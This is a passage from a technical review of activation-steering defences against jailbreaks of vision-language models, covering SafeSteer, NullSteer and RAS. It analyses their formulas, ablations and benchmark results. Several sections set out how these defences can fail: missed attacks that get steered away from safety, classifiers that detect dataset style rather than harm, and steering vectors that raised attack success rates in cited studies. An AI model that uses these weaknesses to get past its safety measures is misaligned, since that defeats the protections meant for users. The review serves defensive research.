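A small neural network, the harm-sensing classifier, sets the strength of the steering. It takes the last token's activations from the last several layers, joined end to end, and outputs a risk p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the input is malicious. Zeng and colleagues train it with focal loss, a version of the usual classification loss that gives less weight to easy examples. The contribution of each example is

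−w·(1 − q)^γ·log q

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and w balances the two classes. With γ = 2, an example with q = 0.9 counts for 1% of its usual weight and one with q = 0.5 for 25%, so the hard cases dominate the training.

The risk then determines a signed strength, and the strength scales the shift:

α = α_init·(2p − 1)

h' = h + α·‖h‖·v_final/‖v_final‖

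SafeSteer adds the vector because v_final points towards safe behaviour. When α is positive, SafeSteer also applies the safety prefix to the response. A risky input therefore gets the prefix's effect twice, once as text and once as a vector. When α is negative, SafeSteer leaves out the prefix and applies the vector in reverse. With α_init = 1, the value that worked best on LLaVA-v1.5, the rule gives these strengths:

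| Risk p | Strength α | Safety prefix | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.9 | on | towards safety, 90% of the activation's length |
| 0.60 | +0.2 | on | towards safety, 20% |
| 0.40 | −0.2 | off | away from safety, 20% |
| 0.05 | −0.9 | off | away from safety, 90% |

SafeSteer limits these large shifts to one layer and the start of the answer. Layers near the fifteenth worked best on LLaVA-v1.5, and steering the first 30 tokens was enough. Steering more tokens generally strengthened the defence but lowered the utility score.

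The gates in ASTRA and CAST are meant to leave harmless inputs almost unchanged, but SafeSteer's gate is close to zero only when the classifier is unsure whether an input is harmful. If the classifier is confident that a holiday photograph and its question are harmless, SafeSteer steers the model almost as strongly as it would for an obvious attack, but in the opposite direction. Zeng and colleagues intend this opposite steering to make ordinary answers more informative.

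SCANS had already reversed the sign of the steering vector for inputs it classified as harmless, but always at full strength. SafeSteer's main innovation here is to vary the steering continuously between full strength in one direction and full strength in the other.

### When the classifier misses an attack

The reversal creates a risk for harmful inputs that the classifier misclassifies as harmless. If the classifier gives an attack p = 0.2, the strength is −0.6. SafeSteer then omits the prefix and pushes the activation away from the safe direction by 60% of its length. The attack may be more likely to succeed than with no defence. This risk follows from the formula, and Zeng and colleagues do not report an experiment that isolates it.

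The nearest evidence comes from text-only models. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) paired each of 100 harmless instructions with a refusing and a complying opening, and extracted a vector that points towards compliance. They then applied it to every input, tested the models on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the responses. The attack success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 2% to 38.5%. The benefit was small by comparison, with the model's refusals of harmless requests falling from 2% to zero.

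A steering vector can weaken a model's safety even if it is unrelated to refusal. When Xiong and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-Chat towards answers in JSON, a data format, the success rate of the same harmful requests rose from 0 to 11.5%. They also found that steering changed the models' word probabilities most in the first few tokens of the answer, which is where SafeSteer intervenes. SafeSteer uses different vectors and strengths, so the effect may differ in size, but it is probably in the same direction.

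SCANS, an earlier method, had a milder form of this problem. Among the four models that Cao and colleagues tested, refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts fell most on Llama2-7b-chat and by 1 to 4.5 points on the other three. These models had strong safety training or at least refused most of the prompts by default, which may have limited the drop.

How much the reversal matters overall depends on how often the classifier misses attacks. Suppose that attacks succeed 4% of the time when the classifier catches them, 63% when the model runs undefended, and 90% after a reversed push. The 4% and 90% are invented for illustration. If the classifier misses 5% of attacks, the overall success rate is 8.3% with the reversal and about 7% without it. If a new kind of attack gets past the classifier half the time, the rates are 47% and about 34%. The reversal therefore does most of its harm on attacks that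 don't resemble the training data.

### What each component contributes

Zeng and colleagues tested the components on LLaVA-v1.5-7B by adding them one at a time. The harmful set has 40 requests about illegal activity from MM-SafetyBench, each presented in eight ways (plainly with a blank image, and through seven attacks), for 320 inputs. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The utility score is the model's result on MM-Vet.

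| Configuration | Attack success rate | Harmful answers (of 320) | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 62.8% | 201 | 28.1 |
| + safety prefix on every input | 21.2% | 68 | 9.2 |
| + classifier, which restricts the prefix to risky inputs | 21.2% | 68 | 27.8 |
| + steering with the raw vector | 13.4% | 43 | 28.0 |
| + safety subspace | 10.9% | 35 | 29.7 |
| + strength proportional to 2p − 1 (full SafeSteer) | 5.9% | 19 | 29.8 |

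SafeSteer prevents 182 harmful answers. The prefix, a prompting technique that involves no steering, accounts for 133 of them, or 73%. The raw vector accounts for another 25 (14%), the subspace for 8 (4%) and the proportional strength for 16 (9%). The classifier prevents none, but it makes the defence usable, because adding the prefix to every input cuts the MM-Vet score by two thirds.

So prompting and classification together account for most of the safety gain and nearly all of the preserved utility. Adding steering to the prefix then cuts the rate of harmful answers from 21.2% to 5.9%, a substantial further reduction of almost three quarters. But every steered configuration also includes the prefix, so the ablation does not show what the vector would achieve alone.

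The subspace has the weakest evidence of improving safety, although Zeng and colleagues present it as the core of the method. With it, harmful answers fell from 43 to 35 on 320 inputs, which is within the range of chance, and the inputs are not independent because the same 40 requests recur in all eight forms. Each component's share of the improvement could also have been different if the proportional strength had been added before the subspace.

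The improvement from the last step is hard to explain. Harmful answers fell from 35 to 19, even though the factor 2p − 1 is never larger than 1 and so can only weaken the steering relative to a fixed strength of α_init. The earlier configurations may have used a different fixed strength. They could also have pushed missed attacks away from safety at full strength, with the proportional rule then weakening those pushes. This seems less likely, because if the classifier had missed many attacks, the success rate should have risen when it began to control the prefix, and it stayed at exactly 68.

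Zeng and colleagues seem to have chosen the settings for LLaVA-v1.5 on the same kind of data they tested on. They report how the average attack success rate and the utility score vary with the layer, the number of dimensions, the strength and the number of steered tokens, and adopt the best value of each. They mention no separate validation set, whereas ASTRA used one. The 5.9% attack success rate is therefore likely somewhat optimistic, though hardly by enough to account for the fall from 62.8%.

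A larger test on other topics, with 30 requests in each of five MM-SafetyBench categories, including fraud, malware and hate speech, and three types of structured image for each request, had a similar outcome. The attack success rate fell from 57.3% to 5.1% on LLaVA-v1.5 and from 22.9% to 5.1% on MiniGPT-4. These results support the system as a whole. Zeng and colleagues also take their breadth as proof that the subspace represents harmfulness in general, but given the ablation, the prefix and the classifier could explain most of the reduction.

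### Effects on ordinary tasks

On LLaVA-v1.5, the full system scores 1.7 points higher on MM-Vet than the undefended model. The gains are largest in spatial reasoning (21.7 to 26.7), knowledge (15.1 to 19.9) and generation (17.0 to 21.6). Defences don't usually improve scores, and the obvious possible cause is the reversed push. If the safe direction partly encodes caution and brevity, moving away from it should make answers fuller.

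The other two models show no such gain. MiniGPT-4 goes from 23.3 to 23.0 and Qwen2.5-VL from 52.6 to 52.5, so the reported improvement of 1 to 2% comes from LLaVA-v1.5 alone. Both results are still good for a defence, since in the same tests ASTRA lost 2.5 to 3.6 points on each model and SCANS lost 3.5 to 7.5.

The ablation suggests that the reversal adds at most about 2 points on MM-Vet for LLaVA-v1.5. Full SafeSteer scores 29.8, and the configuration with only the prefix and the classifier, which does not steer, scores 27.8. On the other two models there is no visible gain to weigh against the risk. Setting α to zero whenever p is below 0.5 would avoid pushing missed attacks towards compliance, but Zeng and colleagues do not report results for this variant.

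MM-Vet also contains few harmless questions that might look dangerous, so a defence can score well on it and still refuse a question about household chemicals or a photograph of a kitchen knife. Requests like these, which XSTest covers for text, would be a harder test of the classifier.

### The evidence for the classifier

Zeng and colleagues evaluate the classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random malicious input a higher risk score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's AUROC ranges from 0.993 to 0.999 across the three models and two sets of malicious inputs. One set contains the eight forms of attack, and the other 300 examples from a part of the JailBreakV-28K benchmark that they had not used in training. The harmless inputs come from MM-Vet in both cases.

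A classifier can reach an AUROC this high by recognising harm, or only by telling one dataset from another. MM-Vet consists of questions about images, whereas 20,000 of the 28,000 examples in *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) are textual jailbreaks with an image attached, including role-play templates, persuasive rewritings and prompts with machine-optimised strings. A classifier could separate many of these from MM-Vet by style.

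The held-out examples may also be more like the training examples than they seem. Luo and colleagues made the 20,000 textual jailbreaks by pairing each of 5,000 prompts with four types of image. Unless Zeng and colleagues split the data by prompt, the same prompt could appear in both training and test with different images. The benchmark's other 8,000 examples use FigStep and query-relevant images, which are also two of the eight forms in the multi-attack set.

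*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) shows how easy this kind of test can be. It describes a detector that measures how far an input lies from 414 examples, taken from a later version of MM-Vet, in the activations of a LLaVA model. The detector used no malicious examples or other information about harm, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.994 when the harmless test inputs came from the same benchmark and the malicious ones from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K. A score above 0.99 in such a setting is therefore not evidence that a detector recognises harm.

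The same paper tested more varied harmless inputs. JailDAM, an existing detector that also learns only from harmless data, had an AUROC of 0.91 in the easy setting. Adding unfamiliar harmless data, including questions about medical images, lowered its AUROC to 0.71 and its precision from 95% to 57%, meaning that over 40% of the inputs it flagged were harmless. SafeSteer's classifier also learns from malicious examples, so it should be less likely to mistake unfamiliar inputs for harmful ones, but Zeng and colleagues' tests would not reveal the problem if it existed. A harmless input that the classifier flagged by mistake would get the prefix and the full push towards safety, so the MM-Vet score of 9.2 in the ablation is a better guide to performance on such inputs than the final 29.8.

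The opposite error, a missed attack, triggers the reversal. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the last-layer activations of text-only models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out data from the same datasets but often failed on other datasets. A classifier for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on harmful questions from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca, recognised only 29.0% of HarmBench requests and 41.7% of AdvBench requests as malicious.

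One test of the classifiers replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent but kept the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless, so they had evidently learned the typical phrasing of harmful datasets more than the harm itself.

SafeSteer's classifier takes similar input, the last token's activations in the final layers. It has the advantage of more varied training data, and a network may learn more than the simple classifiers did. But if it recognised only 29% of a new set of attacks, SafeSteer would push the model away from safety on the other 71%.

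*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* also gives reason for optimism about classifiers of this type. The paper trained its own detectors on the middle layers of two vision-language models, using several harmless and malicious datasets, and held out one family of textual jailbreaks for testing. The best detector reached an average AUROC of 0.986 on LLaVA-v1.6-7B and about 0.98 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but at the chosen thresholds it flagged about 15% and 24% of harmless inputs, respectively.

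Those false alarms illustrate a further limit of AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If a classifier gave every attack a risk of 0.4 and every harmless input a risk of 0.1, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but SafeSteer would reverse the steering on every attack. The steering strength is proportional to 2p − 1, so the scores must fall on the correct side of 0.5 and be about the right size. The ablation suggests that the classifier puts the 320 known attacks on the correct side. Error rates at p = 0.5 on unfamiliar data would be more informative than another AUROC.

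### Training and running costs

SafeSteer leaves the vision-language model's weights unchanged, but its classifier is a network trained on labelled malicious and harmless inputs. A defender also has to train a new classifier for each model, because it takes that model's activations as input. Zeng and colleagues call SafeSteer "training-free and plug-and-play", but SCANS comes closer to that description because its gate needs no trained classifier.

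The main objection is that SafeSteer inherits the limits of its training data. The computing required is a lesser concern, because training a small network on existing benchmarks takes little compute. A defence that needed no training could not overfit to a list of known attacks, and the phrase may lead a reader to expect that generality.

SafeSteer also adds a small but not negligible amount of running time. On LLaVA-v1.5, the average time per response on MM-Vet rose from 1.71 seconds to 2.05, an increase of 20%. Some of the increase may come from computing the raw vector, which requires processing each prompt both with and without the prefix, and some from longer answers. ETA, a defence that generates an answer and then checks and revises it, took 4.27 seconds on the same questions. For plain harmful requests, SafeSteer reduced the average time from 4.26 seconds to 2.42, probably because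 refusals are short.

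## NullSteer: steering only where harmless inputs have no component

NullSteer, which Zhu and colleagues presented at CVPR in June 2026, sets its steering without a threshold or a trained classifier like SafeSteer's. It removes the part of each activation that a sample of harmless activations can account for, and computes the steering from the remainder. If there is no remainder, the shift is zero.

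The technique comes from continual learning, where a model has to learn new tasks without losing old ones. Researchers in that field restrict each weight change to directions in which the old tasks' inputs have no component. AlphaSteer applied the same constraint to refusals in text-only models before NullSteer applied it to images.

### Finding the unused directions

The defender first runs a number N_b of harmless image and text pairs through the model and records one activation for each, at the same layer that ASTRA uses. These activations form the columns of a matrix H_b. It has d rows, where d is the number of entries in an activation. The null space of H_b is the set of directions x that are orthogonal to every column:

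xᵀ·H_b = 0

To find these directions, Zhu and colleagues compute the eigenvectors of the d × d matrix H_b·H_bᵀ. If u is an eigenvector of length 1 and e is its eigenvalue, then

e = uᵀ·H_b·H_bᵀ·u = Σ (hᵢ·u)²

where the sum runs over the harmless activations hᵢ. The eigenvalue is therefore the total squared projection of the harmless sample onto u. If it is zero, no harmless activation in the sample has any component along u. SafeSteer's safety subspace consists of the directions with the largest totals of this kind, computed on different vectors, whereas NullSteer keeps the directions with the smallest.

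The eigenvectors with zero or nearly zero eigenvalues become the columns of a matrix Û, and the projector is

P = Û·Ûᵀ

Multiplying an activation by P keeps its component in the unused directions and deletes the rest. If the chosen eigenvalues are exactly zero, P·H_b = 0.

P also removes the need for ASTRA's separate calibration step. The average of the harmless activations, h0, is a combination of the columns of H_b, so P sends it to zero, and P·h = P·(h − h0) for any activation h. P therefore removes the large component that all activations share, which made ASTRA's uncalibrated cosines nearly useless.

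### The learned map

The defender then collects N_m harmful activations, 96 by default, as the columns of a matrix H_m. The remaining task is to find a d × d matrix Δ that turns the projected harmful activations, P·H_m, into shifts towards refusal. Zhu and colleagues choose the Δ that minimises

‖Δ·P·H_m − R‖² + α·‖Δ·P‖² + β·‖Δ·P·H_m − V‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The first term is small when the shift of each harmful activation is close to its target, a column of R. The second penalises a large map, with a weight of α. The third, with a weight of β, involves V, whose columns are the activation changes that token attribution finds, much as in ASTRA.

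This is a least-squares problem with a direct solution, so no gradient descent is necessary. The published solution is

Δ = (R + β·V)·H_mᵀ·Pᵀ·(P·H_m·H_mᵀ·Pᵀ + (α + β)·P·Pᵀ)⁺

The symbol ⁺ denotes the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that has none. The matrix in the brackets has no inverse because P deletes some directions entirely. While the model answers, NullSteer changes each activation at the chosen layer to

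h' = h + λ·Δ·P·h

where λ sets the overall strength. A value of about 5 gave the best balance on MiniGPT-4. Since Δ and P are fixed in advance, the defender can multiply them into a single matrix. With d = 4,096 this has about 17 million entries, which is little beside the model's 7 billion parameters. The measured cost is correspondingly small, at less than half a millisecond per token on MiniGPT-4.

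The definition of R is not entirely clear. The paper describes its columns as the model's activations when it refuses a query about the same adversarial image. But the update adds the map's output to h, so if that output were a complete refusal activation, the sum would overshoot the refusal state. R makes more sense as a set of refusal directions, that is, differences between refusing and complying activations, and the paper elsewhere describes shifting activations "toward a predefined refusal direction". The example below uses this interpretation.

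### A three-dimensional example

Suppose the harmless sample consists of two activations, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Then H_b·H_bᵀ is the diagonal matrix diag(1, 1, 0), and its only eigenvector with a zero eigenvalue is (0, 0, 1). The projector is P = diag(0, 0, 1), which sets the first two entries of an activation to zero and keeps the third.

A harmful activation (1, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0, 2) after projection. Let its refusal target be the shift (4, 0, −2). With a negligible penalty and no V term, Δ has to send (0, 0, 2) to (4, 0, −2), so it sends (0, 0, 1) to (2, 0, −1). At λ = 1, the harmful activation moves to

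(1, 1, 2) + (4, 0, −2) = (5, 1, 0)

With α = 1, the penalty would reduce the shift to 80% of the target. The two harmless activations project to zero, so they stay unchanged.

NullSteer uses P to restrict only the part of h from which it computes the shift. The map can send that part in any direction, so the shift can leave the null space. In this case, most of the shift lies along the first axis, where harmless inputs have a component. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as restricting steering to directions orthogonal to harmless activations.

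Suppose a harmless input outside the sample has the activation (1, 0, 0.3). Its projection is (0, 0, 0.3), so it shifts by 0.3 × (2, 0, −1) = (0.6, 0, −0.3). This is 15% of the harmful input's shift. At λ = 5, the shift would be (3, 0, −1.5), more than three times as long as the activation.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The example shows the limit of the paper's claim that steering "vanishes for benign prompts". The theorem guarantees zero shift only in the span of the sampled harmless activations, meaning those activations and their linear combinations. Any other harmless activation has a component outside the span, so NullSteer may steer it. Whether harmless inputs in general lie in or near the span is an empirical question.

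The closed-form solution does give harmless inputs some protection outside the span. If the component of an activation outside the span is orthogonal to every column of P·H_m, Δ maps it to zero. With 96 harmful activations, Δ responds to at most 96 directions, so it steers an unusual but harmless photograph only to the extent that the photograph is unusual in the same ways as the harmful sample. For the same reason, NullSteer does not counter a new attack whose distinguishing component is orthogonal to all of those directions.

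Because NullSteer's map is linear, it can steer a harmful activation in the wrong direction. ASTRA's formula takes a maximum with zero, so ASTRA never adds its harmful vector, but NullSteer has no such safeguard. In the example, a harmful activation of (1, 1, −2) would project to (0, 0, −2) and shift by (−4, 0, 2), directly away from refusal. SafeSteer has a similar risk when its classifier misses an attack. How often NullSteer would shift real attacks away from refusal is unknown and should be tested.

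### How many harmless samples are enough

A larger harmless sample should cover more of users' inputs. Zhu and colleagues varied the sample's size, N_b, on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-v1.5 and found that scores on MM-Vet and MMBench, a second test of visual understanding, stopped improving at about N_b = 8. The sentence reporting this gives no unit, so the sample could be eight activations or, if the count is in thousands, eight thousand. The guarantee means something different in each case.

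Eight activations span at most eight directions, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions P would leave at least 4,088 open to steering. The guarantee would be exact but cover almost nothing apart from the centre that all activations share. Computing H_b·H_bᵀ would also be odd, because the paper justifies that step by saying the matrix is much smaller than H_b when N_b is far greater than d.

Eight thousand activations would fit that remark better, but more than d activations from varied inputs will normally span the whole space. No direction then has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so P·H_b is no longer zero, and the defender has to decide which eigenvalues count as nearly zero.

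Adding (1, 0, 0.3) to the harmless sample in the example changes the three eigenvalues to about 2.05, 1 and 0.04. If the defender keeps only directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero, P is zero and NullSteer never steers anything. If the defender treats 0.04 as close enough to zero, the kept direction tilts to about (−0.15, 0, 0.99). The component of (1, 0, 0.3) along that direction falls from 0.30 to 0.14, but (1, 0, 0), which NullSteer previously left alone, now has a component of −0.15. A larger sample therefore extends the guarantee to more inputs but makes it approximate.

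The levelling-off is limited evidence about the quality of P, because these benchmarks were never very sensitive to it. According to the paper, too few harmless samples cause only "minor degradation". This may be because the first few samples already remove the shared centre, which makes up much of a typical activation, or because questions in MM-Vet and MMBench have little in common with the 96 harmful activations. A benchmark of harmless questions that resemble attacks would be a better way to choose N_b.

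### Effects on harmless inputs

NullSteer reduces performance very little on the usual benchmarks. MM-Vet scores rose by 1.65 points for MiniGPT-4 but fell by 1.42 for LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.11 for Qwen2-VL. MMBench scores rose by less than a point on each model. Scores on the safe XSTest prompts rose by 0.2 to 0.9 points, or at most about two prompts in 250.

Zhu and colleagues also plotted activations in two dimensions before and after steering. The harmless clusters overlap almost completely, while the malicious ones move away. The plots support the claim that harmless inputs stay roughly in place, although a two-dimensional plot can hide movement in other dimensions. It would be easy to measure this movement directly by computing the length of λ·Δ·P·h relative to h for harmless inputs outside the sample and reporting its distribution.

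Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested the constraint more demandingly in *PatchBench*, which evaluated AlphaSteer on text-only models alongside three other steering methods, including CAST and a fixed refusal vector. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered and had another language model write 29 variations of each. Ten of these variations were harmless, of which five kept the structure of the original request and five reused its alarming words. WildGuard, a classifier that agreed with human annotators on 92.6% of 202 checked answers, decided whether each response was a refusal.

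The table gives the percentage of harmless variations that each model did not refuse, and the change in its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | No steering | AlphaSteer | Fixed vector | MMLU change, AlphaSteer | MMLU change, fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 94.2 | 66.8 | −4.9 | −20.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2 | 95.8 | 63.2 | −10.3 | −21.6 |
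| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 73.8 | 47.8 | −2.5 | −6.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98.8 | 94.8 | 28.4 | −10.2 | −17.2 |

The constraint helps. On every model, AlphaSteer refused far fewer harmless prompts than the fixed vector did. It also refused far more harmful prompts than the unsteered models did, though on Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B it refused far fewer of them than the fixed vector did.

But the measured effect on harmless inputs was far from zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer caused the model to refuse roughly 117 more of 500 harmless prompts, and on two other models it lowered MMLU scores by about 10 points. MMLU's exam questions are harmless, but if they had all lain in the span of the harmless sample, the scores could not have changed.

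On Llama-3.1-8B, Canesse and colleagues also found that AlphaSteer seldom refused harmless prompts because of alarming words, but often refused those structured like harmful requests. This is expected from the algebra, because any feature that is common in the harmful sample and absent from the harmless one falls outside the span. The map learns to associate that feature with refusal, whether it is a dangerous intention or a way of laying out a question.

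NullSteer is implemented differently and for different models, so the figures do not carry over directly, but the mechanism does. NullSteer's harmful activations come from images altered by PGD and its harmless ones from ordinary inputs, so here too the traces of PGD appear in only one sample. A harmless image with an unusual texture, or a badly compressed photograph, might share some of those traces.

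### Results on known attacks

The main test repeats ASTRA's design, including the 110 jailbreak prompts and the three models. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with ASTRA's first and NullSteer's second.

| Model | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 9.09 / 7.62 | 13.18 / 10.72 | 15.46 / 13.58 | 9.09 / 7.32 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.06 / 4.21 | 5.00 / 4.55 | 18.18 / 15.82 | 15.45 / 13.25 |
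| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 4.55 / 3.18 | 10.91 / 8.75 | 13.64 / 11.48 | 12.43 / 10.25 |

NullSteer is clearly better than no defence. It reduces the success rate of unconstrained attacks on MiniGPT-4 from 53.64% to 7.32%. ASTRA's rate on the same attacks is 9.09%, but NullSteer's advantage over it could be due to chance. The two rates correspond to about 8 and 10 harmful answers out of 110, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, twice the size of the gap.

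None of the twelve gaps exceeds 2.5 points, or three answers. Across all the cells, the average rates are 11.1% for ASTRA and 9.2% for NullSteer. Even if each method's 1,320 answers were independent, this difference would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and they are not independent because each method answered the same 110 prompts repeatedly.

NullSteer's rate is lower than ASTRA's in all twelve cells, which counts in its favour, but the gaps are surprisingly regular. With independent runs of 110 prompts, chance alone would make the gap vary by about 4 points from cell to cell, and a few cells would probably favour ASTRA. The published gaps vary by about half a point. Averaging over many runs on the same prompts would reduce the variation and might also explain the figure of 7.32%, which is not a whole number of answers out of 110. But it would not make the 110 prompts more representative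 of harmful requests in general.

Zhu and colleagues claim in their abstract that NullSteer reduces the attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 by an average of "over 15%". The average reduction from the undefended model is about 39 percentage points, but the claim fits a relative comparison with ASTRA. The average rate on this model is 11.7% with ASTRA and 9.8% with NullSteer, a relative reduction of 16%. The difference is about two answers in 110.

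NullSteer's toxicity scores are also lower than ASTRA's in every comparison, by up to 2.4 points on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL and by 2.8 to 3.8 points on LLaVA-v1.5. On LLaVA-v1.5, NullSteer's scores are still between 22.35% and 39.32%. The ASTRA figures used here are evidently those originally reported. Wu and colleagues reported a toxicity score for ASTRA on LLaVA-v1.5 that was 45 points higher, so a gap of 3 or 4 points is weak evidence that NullSteer is better.

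In a further test, a map built from images at ε = 16/255 limited attacks at ε = 64/255 to a success rate of 9.0%. The paper reports an average of 3.00% for tests with mismatched attack strengths, which is lower than every entry in the table above. This average is hard to reconcile with the main results, because defence should be easier when the construction and test images have the same attack strength.

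NullSteer may have a clearer advantage in the kind of answer it produces. ASTRA subtracts a harmful direction, which sometimes leaves the model describing a lizard instead of refusing, whereas NullSteer steers towards refusal. On MiniGPT-4's jailbreak prompts, the perplexity of the answers was 2.58 with NullSteer, lower than with ASTRA or with no defence. This is consistent with refusal, because stock refusals are very predictable text. On LLaVA-v1.5 the perplexity was 7.23, fairly close to ASTRA's and about twice the undefended model's, so the difference between the methods may be smaller there. Counting explicit refusals would show whether NullSteer produces more of them than ASTRA.

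### The ablation and the sign of V

Zhu and colleagues tested the terms of the objective on MiniGPT-4 under the unconstrained attack. All three versions of the defence include the penalty on large maps.

| Terms in the objective | Toxicity score (%) | Attack success rate (%) | MMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.65 | 34.55 | 35.90 |
| Penalty and R | 3.58 | 8.36 | 36.00 |
| Penalty and V | 4.02 | 8.57 | 36.00 |
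| Penalty, R and V | 2.89 | 7.32 | 36.25 |

The first row does not match the main results, in which the undefended model scores 52.12% for toxicity and 53.64% for attack success under the same attack. The row probably shows the model without an attack, with a misprint in the attack success rate. Its toxicity score is identical to MiniGPT-4's with clean photographs, and its attack success rate of 34.55% differs by one digit from the 24.55% reported for clean photographs. The supplement does not explain the discrepancy, which makes the defence look less effective because the undefended model's scores under attack were higher.

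The other rows differ by little more than one answer in 110. The paper concludes that removing any term "notably weakens the defense", but the table does not support this. It has no row with only the penalty removed, and R and V appear almost interchangeable.

It is puzzling that V works at all, because its sign in the formula is the opposite of what its purpose requires. Each column of V, like the differences that ASTRA averages, is the activation with the influential visual tokens minus the activation without them, so it points towards harm. The third term of the objective is smallest when the shift Δ·P·H_m equals V, so minimising it trains the map to add the harmful direction. To discourage that movement, as the paper intends, the term would have to be ‖Δ·P·H_m + V‖², and the solution would contain R − β·V. The supplement keeps the plus sign before β·V throughout its derivation, so this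 is unlikely to be a slip in one equation.

The ablation suggests that the experiments did not use the formula as printed. In the third row V is the only target, so the formula would steer harmful inputs further towards harm, yet the attack success rate is 8.57%. Reversing the sign of λ could explain this result, but not why the version with R also works, since that version would then push away from refusal. The code may subtract V or compute the difference in the opposite order. It is also conceivable that any sufficiently large shift disrupts the attack, which ASTRA's random-vector control did not rule out either.

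The derivation contains a second error. If X stands for P·H_m, setting the derivative of the printed objective to zero gives

Δ = (R + β·V)·Xᵀ·((1 + β)·X·Xᵀ + α·P)⁺

The published solution has X·Xᵀ + (α + β)·P in the brackets instead. The supplement merges the two targets into one, R + β·V, and moves β into the penalty, which changes the problem. In one dimension, with X = 2, α = β = 1 and both targets equal to 1, the printed objective is smallest at a shift of 0.89, while the published solution gives 1.33. This matters less than the sign of V, since much of the difference is in scale, which λ can compensate for. Anyone implementing NullSteer from the paper still has to choose between the objective and the solution.

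The ablation also doesn't test the effect of the projector P, which distinguishes NullSteer from other learned maps, because every defended version in the table uses it. Fitting Δ without P, on the same harmful activations and with the same penalty, would show how much of the preserved utility comes from the null space and how much comes from benchmark questions looking nothing like the attacks.

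## Methods that learn a risk score or a steering vector from the input

Four other defences, all from 2025, learn part of the steering from examples. Risk-adaptive Activation Steering (RAS) and AutoSteer estimate how risky an input is and use the estimate to control the steering. Learning to Steer (L2S) predicts a separate steering vector for each input but has no gate. SPO-VLM uses reinforcement learning to improve a single vector. Its paper calls the method adaptive but describes adding the same vector to every input.

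ASTRA and NullSteer start from images optimised by PGD. These four systems, whose papers describe no such step, start from harmful text, ordinary harmful questions about images, or structured attacks. A direction built from this material should contain no traces of PGD, but there is also less reason to expect it to stop a perturbation attack.

### RAS: a gate made from the model's own refusals

Park and Choi (2025) introduced RAS in a workshop paper, *Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) developed it further under the name MoRAS in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, which reports the main experiments.

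Both papers attribute image jailbreaks to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens while processing others. LLaVA-1.5-7B attends strongly to the word "bomb" in a request, but only weakly to the visual tokens that show a bomb when it appears only in the picture. Adding a one-sentence description of the image strengthened this attention and made the activations for dangerous and harmless objects easier to tell apart, whereas a safety instruction alone did not. The size of the effect is uncertain because the separation was measured on only 100 images of each kind, too few to estimate how thousands of activation entries vary together. The same pattern appeared with two other sets of images.

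The direction comes from text alone. Park and colleagues give the model 50 harmful questions that GPT-4 wrote and average the last-layer activations for the first three tokens of the replies. This gives a typical refusal activation, μₙ, for each position n. For a new input, the steering vector runs from the current activation to that average:

vₙ = μₙ − hₙ

RAS sets the strength in five steps:

1. The model writes a one-sentence description of the image, including any words in it.
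2. RAS adds a safety instruction and the description to the user's image and question, and the model generates three trial tokens.
3. RAS compares the trial tokens' probabilities, yₙ, with those of a typical refusal, pₙ: S = cos(Σ γⁿ⁻¹·yₙ, Σ γⁿ⁻¹·pₙ).
4. It converts the similarity into a risk: r = 1/(1 + exp(−a·(S − S_b))).
5. The model answers the original question, and RAS changes the first three activations to hₙ' = hₙ + r·vₙ.

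Here yₙ and pₙ each list a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With γ = 0.3, the three positions have weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.09. The baseline S_b is the average similarity over 100 calibration examples. The published settings all make r about 0.99 when S = 1, so the slope a can be calculated from S_b. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, S_b is 0.712 and a is about 16, so a similarity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.03 and a similarity of 0.8 gives a risk of 0.80.

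The workshop version set the baseline S_b to the average over harmful examples only, so roughly half of those examples would fall below it and get a risk under 0.5. The later version takes its examples from AutoSteer's calibration set, which also contains harmless inputs.

The heavy weight on the first token could cause false alarms. Suppose a typical refusal begins "I", "'", "m" and a harmless answer begins "I", "see", "a", with the model nearly certain of each token. Only the first token matches, but the similarity is 1/(1 + 0.09 + 0.0081) = 0.91, and the risk is 0.96. Real probabilities are less extreme, but it would be useful to test the method on harmless requests that call for a first-person answer.

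The last step amounts to interpolation, since

hₙ' = (1 − r)·hₙ + r·μₙ

At r = 1, the refusal activation replaces the model's own, so the reply opens like a refusal whatever the input. The model then continues without steering. The three steered tokens may cover no more than "I'm", so the model has to rely on its earlier training to complete the refusal.

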